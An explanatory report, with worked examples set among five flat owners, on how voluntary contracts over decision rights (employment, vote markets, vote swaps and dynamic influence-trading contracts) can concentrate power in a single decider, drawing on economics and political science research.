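# How voluntary contracts over decision rights can concentrate power in one decision-maker

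## What a decision right is and how it can be sold

A decision right is the recognised power to settle a given question. Examples are a shareholder's vote on a merger and a landlord's choice of tenant. People often trade these rights, mostly without thinking of it as a trade. An employee lets a manager choose his tasks in return for a wage, or a founder gives an investor a veto over the sale of the company. Economists and political scientists have studied such deals since at least the 1950s, usually one kind at a time. This report is about how a long series of them can concentrate power in one decision-maker.

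Suppose that everyone in a group may sell, pledge or hand over the right to decide, and that nobody signs a deal they would rather refuse. Does the trading settle down, or do the rights keep changing hands? If it settles, does one party end up deciding everything, or do several parties each keep some of the rights? Can the people who sold their rights get them back? The answer to one of these questions need not determine the answers to the others. Concentration is much less worrying if the rights disperse again after a year than if it is permanent.

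### The vocabulary

Most of the examples are set in a house with five flats. Each owner has one vote on shared matters such as the roof, and three votes decide a question. If an owner goes abroad and lets a neighbour vote for her until she says otherwise, this is a *delegation*, because she can take the right back. It is a *transfer* if she gives up the vote for good. People pay for both, so payment doesn't distinguish them.

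Any three owners form a *decisive coalition*, a set of parties who can settle a question whatever the others want. A *dictator*, in the formal sense, is one party who forms a decisive coalition alone, such as someone with three of the five votes. She is still a dictator if she consults everybody before deciding.

An *externality* is an effect of a contract on people who are not party to it. If the ground-floor owner lets his flat to a bar, the family upstairs has to live with the noise but receives none of the rent. A *voluntary contract* is a deal that each party would rather accept than refuse, given what everyone else has already done. Someone who signs an expensive lease because every cheaper flat in town has gone signs voluntarily in this sense. This is a weak notion of freedom, because other people's earlier choices may have removed the better options.

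*Power and freedom in mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2026) defines a dictator precisely for procedures in which nobody gains by misreporting their preferences. A person's menu is the set of outcomes that can result when her preferences vary and everyone else's stay fixed. A dictator's menu contains every possible outcome, while everyone else's contains only one. In a yes-or-no vote, the paper calls a person "decisive" when her menu contains both answers, which depends on how the others vote. This differs from a decisive coalition, as defined above, which wins however the others vote. Menus measure power, not welfare. The paper gives the example of a benevolent master's slave, who may live well but has no power.

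### Employment as the simplest sale

Employment is the clearest example of selling a decision right. Simon (1951), in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, compared it with an ordinary sale. In a sales contract, the two sides agree on the task and the price at the start. In an employment contract, they agree on a wage and a set of tasks, which Simon called the worker's "area of acceptance", and the employer picks from the set later, once she knows what she needs. His model shows when both sides would prefer the employment contract and what limits they would put on the employer's authority.

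In an invented example, a shop owner needs help tomorrow and does not know whether the day will be busy or quiet, which are equally likely. Serving customers is worth 150 to her on a busy day and 40 on a quiet one. Stocktaking is worth 70 on a busy day and 110 on a quiet one. The worker's effort, valued in money, is 60 for serving and 50 for stocktaking. If they must fix the task today, they do best with stocktaking, which is worth 90 to her on average and leaves 40 to share after subtracting his effort. If the contract lets her choose the task in the morning, she orders serving on busy days and stocktaking on quiet ones. That is worth 130 to her on average, and his effort averages 55, which leaves 75 to share. At a wage of 70, the worker gains 15 on average and the owner gains 60. No fixed-task contract could give them both that much.

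Suppose a third task is added, cleaning out the cold store, which is worth 160 to her on any day and which he would not do for less than 200. If the contract allowed it, she would order it every morning, because once the wage is fixed her choice depends only on her own benefit. He would want at least 200 to agree to that, which is more than she would pay. Both therefore prefer a contract in which he sells her the choice between the first two tasks, which he hardly minds, and keeps the right to refuse the third.

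Simon (1991) pointed out forty years later that, by headcount, most of the actors in a modern economy are employees, and he asked why they are not all independent contractors. Chaserant (2010), in *L'autorité ne fait pas le contrat de travail*, reads the model as a one-off sale plus a call option (a paid right to choose later) on the employee's tasks, and argues that this does not fit continental law, which defines employment by the employee's subordination.

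In most modern societies, a worker cannot sign away the right to choose his own actions. Raith (2023), in *Employee or Contractor?*, therefore rebuilds Simon's model without legal enforcement. The employer's only sanction is dismissal, and the worker obeys because the job is worth keeping. His wage must therefore be somewhat above his expected costs, and this premium shrinks the more both sides care about the future. In the terms above, the worker has delegated the right. He can take it back by quitting, but he then loses the premium.

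In Raith's model, people can sell decision rights even when the buyer will not make better use of them. Suppose a day's work is always worth 150 to the employer and costs the worker 40 on good days and 80 on bad ones, equally often, and only he knows which kind of day it is. To be sure of a contractor every day, she must offer 80, which leaves him 20 ahead on average. An employee costs her the average, 60, plus the premium. The same work gets done either way, but with an employee she keeps most of the 20 that a contractor would have kept. Workers accept because they compete for the job beforehand. Raith finds that an employer may prefer employment even when it is less efficient, and that she may keep the choice of tasks even when returning it to the worker would be efficient.

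Holding a decision right does not guarantee control over the outcome. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In its model, a boss and a subordinate each try to learn which project is best. A boss who has learned this picks her own favourite, while a boss who has not does best to approve whatever an informed subordinate proposes. If she learns the facts with probability 0.2 and he learns them with probability 0.9, his proposal is adopted in 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of cases, although she could overrule him every time. (The paper uses "delegation" for giving the subordinate a right that the boss cannot overrule, which would count here as a transfer for the decision concerned.) The model implies that concentration is partly self-limiting, because a boss with formal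 authority over too many matters has too little time to learn about each and loses effective control of some. Similarly, a party that collects rights faster than it can study the questions ends up approving other people's proposals. The strength of this effect depends on how much the holder can attend to, which may differ greatly between a person, a firm and an AI agent (an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and can act through tools, accounts or contracts).

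### Two sales among five voters

An employee sells control over his own working day. A voter sells a share of control over everybody, and the arithmetic changes.

The five flat owners, Ada, Ben, Carl, Dora and Emil, can form 32 different groups, counting the empty one. Sixteen of these are decisive coalitions, meaning that they hold at least three votes: ten groups of three, five of four, and one of all five. The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures influence by counting the cases in which one party's vote changes the result. A decisive coalition of three fails if any member leaves, so the ten groups of three give 30 cases. The larger coalitions would still have at least three votes after losing one member, so they add none. Each owner accounts for 6 of the 30 cases and so has an index of 1/5.

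If Ada buys Ben's vote, she holds two of the five votes and needs only one of Carl, Dora and Emil to form a majority, though those three can still outvote her together. The number of decisive coalitions is still 16, because whenever the five people split into two camps, exactly one camp holds at least three votes. But the number of coalitions with no member to spare falls from ten to four. Ada is now critical in 12 coalitions, Carl, Dora and Emil in 4 each, and Ben, who has no vote, in none. Her index is 12/24, or one half, although she holds only 40% of the votes.

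Then she buys Carl's. The 16 decisive coalitions are now the 16 groups that include Ada, so each depends on her and on no one else.

| | Ada's votes | Ada's share of votes | Decisive coalitions (with no member to spare) | Ada's Banzhaf index | Dora's Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any sale | 1 of 5 | 20% | 16 (10) | 6/30 = 1/5 | 6/30 = 1/5 |
| After Ben sells | 2 of 5 | 40% | 16 (4) | 12/24 = 1/2 | 4/24 = 1/6 |
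| After Carl sells | 3 of 5 | 60% | 16 (1) | 16/16 = 1 | 0 |

Dora and Emil sold nothing. They still own their votes and may attend the meeting, but the second sale left them with no influence, and nobody paid them for the loss. The first sale had already reduced their influence. Before it, Dora's vote decided the outcome in 6 of the 16 ways the other four owners might vote, and afterwards it did so in only 4. This loss of influence is a pure externality because it falls entirely on people outside the contract.

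The index is calculated as if every combination of yes and no votes were equally likely, but real neighbours do not vote at random. As long as Dora agrees with Ada about everything, she will never notice the change, but if they disagree, she will have no way to affect the outcome.

### Why one decider is cheap, and for whom

A group might accept Ada partly because she saves its members the time they would spend reaching agreement. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a chapter of Buchanan and Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), starts from the cost of reaching agreement. When a decision would benefit several people, each has reason to hide how much they want it, to get a larger share of the gain. The resulting bargaining takes time and adds nothing to the total gain. Its cost to each participant rises with the number of people who must agree, probably at an increasing rate. Judged by this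 cost alone, dictatorship is the best rule. Any group with more than one decider therefore has a reason to centralise, even if it has already centralised a little.

Buchanan and Tullock weigh the costs of reaching a decision against external costs, the harm a person expects from decisions that go against him. A person who thinks a sole decider might hurt him will never rationally agree to hand over anything important. He will favour the rule with the lowest total of the two costs, which is rarely dictatorship or unanimity. People who want much the same things have less to fear from letting a few of them decide, and someone who can move elsewhere cheaply can lose at most the cost of moving. Buchanan and Tullock grant that if the common good were easy to identify and the decider reliably benevolent, handing everything to one person might look perfectly rational.

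Their brake works because each person is choosing a rule for the whole group and counts the harm that the rule might do to him. Nobody in the house chose such a rule. Ben and Carl each weighed Ada's money against what he stood to lose himself, and neither counted the harm to Dora and Emil. Selling decision rights piecemeal preserves the savings from having one decider but removes part of the brake.

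Terry Moe's *Power and Political Institutions* (2005) makes a broader complaint of this kind about the later school of political scientists who explain institutions as voluntary cooperation for mutual gain. He argues that this explanation may hold for the people inside the deal. Anyone who expects to lose in a competitive market can walk away, but in politics the winners' agreement also binds people who never joined it and cannot practically leave. The same institution can therefore be both cooperation among insiders and power over everyone else. Ada's power over Dora and Emil came from her cooperation with Ben and Carl.

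Dora and Emil could sometimes have paid Carl not to sell, but Moe points out that such bargains are expensive to arrange. He adds that the school he criticises treats high bargaining costs as the reason institutions exist, so it cannot ignore those costs when losers need compensation. Even if Dora and Emil do pay Carl, they are poorer than if Ada had never made an offer.

Moe also questions the word "voluntary", using an argument he credits to the political scientist Lloyd Gruber. On Gruber's account, Mexico would have preferred no North American trade bloc, but once the United States and Canada moved ahead with one, Mexico could only join or stay outside. It chose freely between those options and joined, but was worse off than before. Moe allows that other scholars may dispute the example, since what Mexico expected under each alternative is hard to calculate, but the argument does not depend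 on the example. When Carl decides whether to sell, he compares Ada's offer with the 1/6 that Ben's sale left him, not with the 1/5 he began with. His sale is voluntary by the definition above, even though he may wish that nobody had started selling.

Moe observes that a public agency usually takes a strong coalition to create but a much weaker one to protect, because blocking new legislation is easier than passing it. In the house, a small, extreme case, Ben and Carl both had to consent to make Ada the sole decider. A motion to give them their votes back would need three votes, and it can't pass without Ada because she holds all three.

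## Markets in which votes are bought before a decision

Ada had no competition when she bought Ben's and Carl's votes. *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* (Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey, 2012) models a market in which every owner can bid. In the equilibrium it describes, any trade leaves one voter with a majority. Since the 1960s, many economists have hoped that such a market would instead spread votes among the people who care most about the question. Majority voting counts a mild preference as much as a strong one, whereas a market would let people with a lot at stake buy influence from people with little.

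### Why an ordinary price fails

In an example from the paper, Maud, Mary and Eve vote between two options. Maud and Mary prefer the same one, which is worth 10 to Maud and 12 to Mary. Eve prefers the other, which is worth 30 to her. Eve loses under majority rule, but she could pay Maud and Mary 13 each for their votes and leave all three better off.

Yet no single price makes the number of votes wanted equal the number on offer. Eve needs only one extra vote. Once she has bought Maud's, Mary's vote is worthless and Mary will sell it at any price above zero, so more votes are on offer than Eve wants. If the price is too high for Eve, Maud and Mary both still want to sell. If the price is zero, Eve wants a vote but nobody has a reason to sell. There is still no such price if the three don't know which option the others prefer.

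Casella and colleagues avoid this problem by using a weaker definition of equilibrium, which they call *ex ante competitive equilibrium*. Each voter does the best she can given the price and what the others are doing, and she may choose at random between buying and selling. Supply has to equal demand only on average. When actual supply and demand differ, a rationing rule picks at random which orders to fill. Under the rule the paper mostly uses, the market fills an order for several votes completely or not at all.

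The model has an odd number of voters, *n*, who each have one vote on a single yes-or-no question. Each voter is equally likely to favour either answer, and only she knows her stake, which is how much getting her preferred answer is worth to her. No voter runs short of money or is averse to risk.

In the equilibrium, only the two voters with the highest stakes try to buy votes. Each either tries to buy (*n* − 1)/2 votes, which with her own make a bare majority of the *n* votes, or offers her own vote for sale. Everyone else sells. If the highest stake is more than about 3% above the next one, the voter with the highest stake always tries to buy. Her rival tries with probability (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1), and the price of a vote is the rival's stake divided by *n* + 1, which makes the rival gain equally from buying and selling. The market works much like an auction for the right to be dictator on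 this one question.

### The market among five owners

Suppose the five flat owners must decide whether to install a lift, and their stakes are 900 for Ada, 600 for Ben, 450 for Carl, 300 for Dora and 150 for Emil. The price is 600/6, or 100 a vote. Ada orders two votes. Ben orders two with probability 2/3 and otherwise offers his own. On average, buyers order as many votes as sellers offer, 3⅓.

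If Ben sells, Ada buys votes from two of the four sellers. If Ben bids, he and Ada each order two votes but only three are for sale, so under the rule one of them gets two votes and the other gets none. Ada therefore ends up with three votes two times in three, and Ben does one time in three.

Ben has no reason to change his plan, because offering to sell and bidding are each worth 350 to him on average. If he offers to sell, Ada decides, and he gets his way half the time, which is worth an average of 300 to him. He also has an even chance of selling his vote for 100, which adds 50. If he bids, half the time he pays 200 for a decision worth 600 to him, a net gain of 400. The other half, Ada decides and he averages 300.

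Buying a single vote is a poor strategy for both Ada and Ben. If Ben bought one, Ada could still buy a majority from the remaining sellers, and his two votes would be useless. If Ada bought one, Ben would outvote her whenever he bid for two, and her average gain would fall from about 617 to about 460. A vote has value only if it changes the result, so a buyer wants either enough votes to decide the outcome or none. Trade in the model therefore produces a dictator rather than spreading influence among the people with high stakes.

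The only exception is when the two highest stakes are almost equal. The voters with those stakes then sometimes offer to sell, and if both offer at once, nobody buys and the group votes as usual. In a committee of five, the chance of this is at most 1 in 36.

The result has limits. Casella and colleagues prove that their equilibrium is the only one with trade when there are three voters, but they do not prove this for larger groups. An equilibrium in which nobody trades also always exists, because a lone trader has no partner. Finally, the winner becomes dictator for only one decision. The model has no later votes for which anyone could save influence, and it does not explain how someone could keep a majority.

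### Who gains and who loses

Without a market, an owner gets her way if at least two of the other four agree with her, and the probability of that is 11/16, or about 69%. With a market, the dictator always gets her way and everyone else does half the time. Payments between the owners don't change the total.

| | Stake | Average gain under majority voting | Average gain with the market |
|---|---|---|---|
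| Ada | 900 | 619 | 617 |
| Ben | 600 | 413 | 350 |
| Carl | 450 | 309 | 286 |
| Dora | 300 | 206 | 211 |
| Emil | 150 | 103 | 136 |
| Total | 2,400 | 1,650 | 1,600 |

The market leaves the house 50 worse off on average, and Ada, Ben and Carl all do worse than they would if nobody could trade. Ada usually wins the auction but does slightly worse overall, because she has to pay for her votes and sometimes loses to Ben. Carl still sells because, if he kept his vote, Ada or Ben could buy a majority from the others, and he would get only 225.

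Suppose instead that Carl, Dora and Emil care much less, with stakes of 150, 100 and 50. Ada and Ben bid as before, because the price depends only on Ben's stake. Majority voting would now yield about 1,238 in total and the market 1,300, so giving the decision to one of the two people who care most works better than voting when the others care little.

For the market to beat majority voting, the gap between the top stakes and the rest must widen as the group grows. Casella and colleagues find that with 501 voters, the highest stake must be at least about 20 times the average of the stakes below the top two. If stakes are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the market does worse than majority voting for a group of any size. However the stakes are spread, majority voting is better once the group is large enough.

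As a group of *n* voters grows, each voter's chance of becoming dictator in a vote market falls in proportion to 1/*n*, while her chance of casting the deciding vote in an ordinary election falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/√*n*. In a group of 501, a voter gets her way about 51.8% of the time under majority rule. In a market, everyone but the dictator gets their way 50% of the time. The difference is small for each person, but 500 people lose by it and only the dictator gains.

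### What happened in the laboratory

People do buy votes, for example by buying online tokens that carry voting rights, but most vote trading is illegal or leaves no public record. Casella and colleagues therefore tested the model on students at the California Institute of Technology in 2009. Four sessions had five participants each and four had nine. Each session had 20 rounds, with a new set of stakes after every five. Everyone started each round with one vote, and the computer gave each participant a stake and a preferred option. Participants then had two minutes to post and accept offers for votes before the count.

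Prices started above the predicted level and fell as people gained experience. Dislike of risk could explain some of the excess, because buying a majority removes all doubt about the result. In the model, dislike of risk can at most double the price. With five voters and a second-highest stake of 501, the model predicts a price between 84 and about 167, and the estimated long-run price in one such market was 117. Casella and colleagues could not reject the predicted range in six of the eight combinations of group size and stakes. They narrowly rejected it in the other two, both with groups of nine, where the estimates were 136 and 143 and the upper limit was 100.

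Dictators were common in the small groups. In rounds with five voters, one of the two participants with the highest stakes bought a majority 62.5% of the time, rising to 80% in the last five rounds. With one set of stakes, where the top two were well above the rest, this happened in all 20 rounds. In groups of nine, where a buyer needed four extra votes, the figure was 10% overall and 20% in the last five rounds. All of those late dictatorships happened in a single session, so they are weak evidence that larger groups would produce dictators more often with practice. The researchers suspect that two minutes was too short for a group of nine. Participants also mostly traded one vote at a time, although the software let them order a whole package, and high prices made a majority expensive.

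The market's effect on payoffs was close to the prediction. The market did significantly worse than majority voting would have in all four cases where many people had high stakes. It did significantly better in only one case, a group of nine with mostly low stakes. In half of the cases, participants earned more than the theory predicted because fewer of them became dictators.

### When everyone knows which side is larger

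*Democracy Undone* (Casella and Turban 2014) extends the model to votes in which people know which side has the majority, as they do in most real votes. Now only the person with the highest stake on each side buys votes. Each tries to buy enough to control the result alone, and everyone else sells, even when this helps their opponents. The majority's buyer has to buy votes from her own allies, who would otherwise sell them to the other side.

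The size of the majority hardly matters, because nearly all of its members are selling. In a group of nine with a single dissenter and evenly spread stakes, the dissenter wins at least 33% of the time, although his stake would exceed the combined stakes of the other eight at most one time in nine. The minority's bidder is also, if anything, more eager to buy, since he is certain to lose without a trade. In very large groups, the leading voters on both sides almost always bid, and the rationing rule selects one of them at random. The minority's chance of winning therefore approaches one half, whether it makes up 40% of the voters or 10%. Compared with ordinary majority voting, the average voter loses 25% of her expected gain if the minority is a third of the group, and more than 40% if it is 15%.

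That limit assumes that the minority's stakes are not typically much higher than the majority's, and that the rationing rule fills each order completely or not at all. If the minority's stakes are typically much higher, the market may do better than majority voting even in a large group. Under a rationing rule that makes buyers accept and pay for part of an order, Casella and Turban find the same pattern of two bidders, but the conditions that guarantee this equilibrium almost never hold in a very large group.

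In a laboratory experiment reported in *Vote Trading With and Without Party Leaders*, Casella, Palfrey and Turban (2014) had a majority of three voters face a minority of two, and let them trade votes before the decision. The minority would have won about 22.5% of the time if outcomes had been efficient, and the theory predicted that it would win 52.5% of the time. In all six sessions the minority won more often than was efficient but less often than predicted, and participants earned less than they would have without trade.

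In four other sessions, each side had a single leader, one with three votes and the other with two, and only the leaders could trade. Payoffs were higher than without trade in every session, and most of the remaining losses came from deals that the leaders failed to make. A leader who counts the interests of all her members ignores no one on her own side when she trades, so most of the externality disappears. But her members must first give her their decision rights and trust her. The experiment did not test that trust, because each leader was a single participant who played for her own stake.

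### Votes traded for votes

When a group votes on several questions at once, its members may swap votes without money. Casella and Palfrey (2018) studied repeated swaps of this kind in *Trading Votes for Votes*. In their model, a set of voters trades whenever all of them would prefer the results of an immediate vote after the trade to the results of one before it. The paper calls an allocation of votes *pivot-stable* if a finite number of trades can lead to it and nobody wants to trade further.

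One of their examples has five voters and two proposals. Here the voters are the flat owners, and the proposals are a new roof and a bicycle shed. Each number is what a proposal is worth to an owner if it passes.

| | Ada | Ben | Carl | Dora | Emil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Shed | −1 | 2 | 1 | −2 | 2 |

Without any trades, both proposals would pass by three votes to two, leaving Carl and Dora with −1 each. Carl mainly wants to stop the roof and Dora mainly wants to stop the shed, so he trades his shed vote for her roof vote. Now both proposals fail and everyone gets 0. Carl and Dora each gain 1, but the other three lose, and Emil alone loses 3. Ada and Ben respond by trading her shed vote for his roof vote. Both proposals pass again, and no group can agree on another trade. Ada and Carl now hold two roof votes each, Ben and Dora hold two shed votes each,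 and Emil holds one of each, so nobody has a majority on either proposal.

Trading ends because people give up votes on matters they care less about for votes on matters they care more about. If each voter's votes are weighted by how much she cares about each question, every such swap raises the total, which has a maximum. This argument does not cover the general case, because some trades lower a voter's total. Casella and Palfrey show that even then, some sequence of trades always leads to a stable allocation, however many voters and proposals there are. If people trade only in pairs and exchange no more votes than they need to change the results, every sequence leads to one. Stability is no longer guaranteed if traders look ahead to the whole chain of later deals.

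An allocation in which one voter has a majority on every question is also stable, since nobody can offer her anything she wants. So swapping votes can leave power dispersed, but the theory doesn't guarantee that it will. If all swaps are one for one, nobody's total number of votes changes. In the house, each owner starts with two votes and would need six to control both proposals, so one-for-one swaps can't make anyone dictator over both. Buying votes with money removes this limit, because a buyer can gain votes on one question without giving up votes on another. Swaps of unequal numbers of votes, which the paper allows, also remove it.

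### Middlemen

In all the markets above, each question has only two possible results. When there are more policies to choose from, a party may buy votes to pass on to another party. *Power Brokers* (Iaryczower and Oliveros, 2013) models a legislature in which three parties meet in randomly chosen pairs. When two parties meet, one of them may offer to buy the other's votes or sell its own in return for favours. A party that sells drops out of the negotiations. A party with a majority may adopt its favourite policy at once or continue to bargain.

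Under some preferences, a middleman buys votes from one party and sells them to another, although those two would not have dealt with each other directly. Iaryczower and Oliveros show that this cannot happen when there are only two policies. It also cannot happen when the middleman cares only about payment, because such a middleman adds nothing to what the other two could achieve between themselves.

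A new policy still passes only when one party holds a majority and chooses it, so the model formally ends with a dictator. But the party that collects votes early may not be the one that decides, because even a party with a majority may sell its votes. If the majority party would lose 50 from adopting the other party's policy instead of its own, and the other party would gain 80, any price between 50 and 80 leaves both better off. Iaryczower and Oliveros find that the majority party then sells, and that its power to act alone can raise the price it gets. In some cases, a middleman who buys and resells votes changes which policy the parties reach, and the new policy is better for the three of them in total.

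## Giving up influence later to get one's way now

In a market for votes, a buyer offers money or a vote on another question. Two partners who face the same kind of decision every month can also offer influence over later decisions. In *From equals to despots*, Carrasco, Fuchs and Fukuda (2019) derive the best contract for such a pair when side payments (money or goods that compensate someone for a decision that goes against her) are impossible. The partners may start as equals, and both gain by signing, but in the long run one of them has nearly all the influence.

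The paper's examples include the members of a monetary union and the managers of two divisions in a firm. Suppose Ada and Ben share a boiler in the house and together set its temperature each month, on a scale from −1 for cool to 1 for warm. Each has a new favourite setting every month, which the other cannot observe. All values between −1 and 1 are equally likely, and earlier favourites don't help predict later ones. If the setting is *a* and a partner's favourite is *t*, that partner suffers a loss of (*a* − *t*)².

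### Why both partners exaggerate

If both told the truth, choosing the midpoint of their favourites would minimise their combined loss. Each would then lose 1/6 a month on average. If Ada decided alone, she would lose nothing and Ben would lose 2/3, so their combined loss would be twice as large.

Under the midpoint rule, partners gain by exaggerating. Suppose Ada's favourite is 0.3. Ben's is 0 on average, so an honest claim gives her an average setting of 0.15. If she claims 0.6, the average setting is the 0.3 she wants. Both partners therefore do best by claiming double their true favourites, as far as the scale allows. If the scale had no ends and both did this, they would each lose 1/3 a month on average, which is no better than leaving the boiler at 0 for ever.

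Half the time, a partner's favourite lies beyond 0.5 in either direction, and she would claim that end of the scale. Otherwise, she would exaggerate but stop short of the end. If her favourite is 0.01, she would claim 0.02 rather than 1, because Ben may also want a warm house this month, and two high claims would make it far too hot. Since their wishes sometimes agree, the partners can share some information honestly even if they decide only once. But then they can discourage exaggeration only by making the setting respond less to their claims. Carrasco and Fuchs note in *From Equals to Despots*, an earlier draft of the same work, that this pulls decisions towards the centre.

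### What an extreme claim should cost

Partners who expect to meet again can make an extreme claim expensive. When Ada claims *r*, Ben's average loss under the midpoint rule is *r*²/4 + 1/12, so her claim costs him *r*²/4 more than a claim of 0 would. Suppose that Ada has to bear this cost herself. Apart from a constant, her average loss is now

(*r*/2 − *t*)² + *r*²/4,

which is lowest when *r* = *t*. With a favourite of 0.3, she loses 0.045 by telling the truth, 0.05 by claiming either 0.2 or 0.4, and 0.09 by claiming 0.6. Arrow, and separately d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, proposed charges of this kind in 1979 for people who can pay in money.

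Ada and Ben have no money to exchange, but they can change the weights they give to each other's claims. If Ada's claim has weight *g*, the setting is *g* times her claim plus (1 − *g*) times Ben's. If the weights stayed fixed and both were honest, Ada would lose (2/3)(1 − *g*)² a month on average and Ben would lose (2/3)*g*². Lowering *g* raises Ada's average loss and reduces Ben's, so Ada can compensate Ben by accepting a lower weight.

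A simplified contract shows how this works. Suppose that a loss next month matters 90% as much as the same loss this month. To a good approximation, both partners will be honest if Ada's weight changes each month by

(1/12) × [(1 − *g*)(Ben's claim² − 1/3) − *g*(Ada's claim² − 1/3)].

The average squared claim is 1/3, so a partner loses weight by making a more extreme claim than usual and gains weight by making a milder one. The table shows four invented months.

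| Month | Ada's favourite | Ben's favourite | Ada's weight | Setting | Ada's weight next month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 50.0% | 0.40 | 46.7% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 46.7% | 0.48 | 44.2% |
| 3 | −1.0 | 0.0 | 44.2% | −0.44 | 40.2% |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 40.2% | −0.50 | 43.6% |

Ada has strong wishes three months in a row, and each time she gives up some weight in later decisions to get her way. A claim of −1 would have moved the setting by 0.50 in the first month, but by the third month it moves the setting by 0.44. In the fourth month, Ben feels strongly and Ada regains some weight. Carrasco and colleagues compare this to spending political capital.

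The more patient the partners are, the smaller the changes in weight needed to keep them honest, because they care more about the many months each change lasts. Carrasco and colleagues prove that sufficiently patient partners can come as close as they like to the result they would achieve if each knew what the other really wanted. They never quite reach it, because that would require fixed weights, and then they would start to exaggerate again.

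### What the best contract maximises

The exact optimum is more complicated than this simplified contract, but two rules describe it. The first says how to choose the setting. Each month, the partners pick the *a* that maximises

γ_A × ũ_A(*a*, *t*_A) + γ_B × ũ_B(*a*, *t*_B),

where *t*_A and *t*_B are their claims. The numbers γ_A and γ_B are Pareto weights, the weights that a joint plan gives to each party's preferences, and they add up to 1. The function ũ is a partner's *virtual utility*, an idea from the economist Roger Myerson. It is her ordinary utility *u*, corrected for the cost of preventing lies:

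ũ(*a*, *t*) = *u*(*a*, *t*) × [1 + Σ λ(*t*→*s*)/*f*(*t*)] − Σ λ(*s*→*t*) × *u*(*a*, *s*)/*f*(*t*).

*f*(*t*) is the probability that her favourite is *t*. The number λ(*s*→*t*) measures how much the pair sacrifices to stop a partner with favourite *s* from claiming *t*, and it is zero if she isn't tempted to. The sums run over all other possible favourites *s*, and the model allows any finite number of them. *The Dynamics of Decision Taking*, a thesis chapter on a closely related model, explains that the first correction reflects how tempted she is to lie, and the second reflects how tempted she would be to make the same claim if her favourite were different.

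Suppose that Ada claims 1, and that the only temptation to guard against is that she might claim 1 when her favourite is 0.5. If λ(0.5→1)/*f*(1) is 0.2, her virtual utility is

−(*a* − 1)² + 0.2(*a* − 0.5)² = −0.8(*a* − 1.125)² + a constant.

The partners should therefore act as if she wanted 1.125 but cared only 80% as much. If Ben also claims 1 under the same conditions, they should set the boiler at 1.125, if it goes that high, which is warmer than either wants. This hurts them both a little, but it would do much more harm to someone who claimed 1 but wanted 0.5. Carrasco and colleagues confirm that the best contract may include such overshooting.

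The second rule says how the weights change:

new γ_A/γ_B = old γ_A/γ_B × *c*_A/*c*_B, where *c* = 1 + [Σ λ(*t*→*s*) − Σ λ(*s*→*t*)]/*f*(*t*).

This rule applies as long as neither partner has reached full control. A claim that others would like to imitate has a *c* below 1 and lowers the weight of the partner who makes it. In the example, Ada's *c* is 0.8. If Ben's is 1, the ratio of Ada's weight to Ben's falls from 1 to 0.8, and Ada's share falls from 50% to about 44%.

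### Why the weights drift to a corner

The λ terms cancel when averaged over all possible favourites, so each partner's *c* is 1 on average. The ratio of Ada's weight to Ben's still rises on average, because dividing by a number that varies around an average of 1 gives a result that averages more than 1. For example, if each partner's *c* is independently either 0.8 or 1.2 with equal probability, a ratio of 1 stays at 1 half the time, rises to 1.5 a quarter of the time and falls to 2/3 a quarter of the time. The average is about 1.04, and the same is true of the ratio of Ben's weight to Ada's. Ada's share of the total weight is 50%, 60% or 40% in these cases and still averages 50%, so neither partner expects to gain at the other's expense, but the weights become more unequal on average.

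A rising average alone doesn't prove that one partner ends up in control. That happens mainly because the weights cannot settle anywhere between the extremes. As long as both partners have influence, each is tempted to exaggerate, and the contract must respond by moving the weights after some combinations of claims. Those combinations keep recurring, so the weights keep moving. The temptation disappears only when one partner decides alone. That partner has no reason to lie because she gets what she asks for, and the other has none because his claims have no effect.

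The theorem has two versions. In the first, one partner's loss from giving the other a little more always stays in proportion to the other's gain. The weights then converge to a corner with probability 1, even if they never reach it in a finite time. The boiler example falls under the second version, because when Ada has all the influence, giving 1% of it to Ben makes her worse off by about 0.00007 a month and him better off by about 0.013, roughly 200 times as much. Near such a corner, the contract can raise the dominant partner's prospects only by smaller and smaller steps, so she may never gain complete control. The theorem then guarantees only that the weights come as close as you like to at least one corner again and again, and stay that close for stretches of any length. Power may still pass from one near-dictator to the other.

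In the simplified boiler contract, Ada's weight typically changes by less than two percentage points a month, and many of the changes cancel out. A rough calculation suggests that one partner would need several hundred months to gain nearly full control. If a loss next month mattered 99% as much as one this month, gaining that control would take more than a hundred times as long. Patient partners, who come closest to efficiency, therefore also take the longest to produce a dictator.

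Ada and Ben sign before they know their favourites, and a court or some other authority enforces the contract, so each partner transfers influence rather than delegating it. Carrasco and colleagues also require the contract to be *renegotiation-proof*, meaning roughly that the partners never reach a point where they would both rather replace it. This doesn't help Ben once Ada decides everything, because he would like to renegotiate but she would not. Unlike the owners who lost influence when Ada bought votes, Ben agreed to the arrangement, and it was a good deal for him when he signed. The total loss doubles if one partner takes over, but that is usually so far in the future that it matters little when they sign.

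The best contract leads to dictatorship, but some other ways of trading present influence for future influence do not. In 2005, Casella proposed giving each committee member a new vote every period, which the member may save for later. Under the contract of Carrasco and Fuchs, by contrast, partners can in effect borrow votes from the future, and one of them eventually runs out. In 2007, Jackson and Sonnenschein proposed letting each person make each possible claim only a fixed number of times, in line with how often it should be true. Carrasco and colleagues grant that this scheme also comes close to efficiency for patient people and does not lead to a dictator, although it can leave people even worse off in the long run.

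The draft by Carrasco and Fuchs states the result for any finite number of equal partners. The published paper proves it only for two, because some members of a larger group might renegotiate among themselves. In a very large group, one person's claim barely affects the decision, so members gain little by lying and the problem the contract solves mostly disappears.

### Two simulations

Carrasco and colleagues computed one example of each version. In the first, which resembles the boiler, each partner's favourite is one of twelve evenly spaced values from −1.1 to 1.1, and the partners may choose any setting from −1.3 to 1.3. In the simulated history, one partner holds almost all the weight for a long time, until a long run of unfavourable months shifts almost all of it to the other. These shifts are rare, and the weight is more evenly divided for only a small share of the time.

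The second example is a pair who insure each other. Each period, each partner earns 0, 0.8 or 1.6 with equal probability, and only that partner knows the amount. The joint decision is how much one pays the other, up to 0.8. This payment is the decision itself, not a side payment for something else. In the simulated history, one partner becomes a permanent dictator, which here means receiving the largest allowed payment every period, whatever the other earns.

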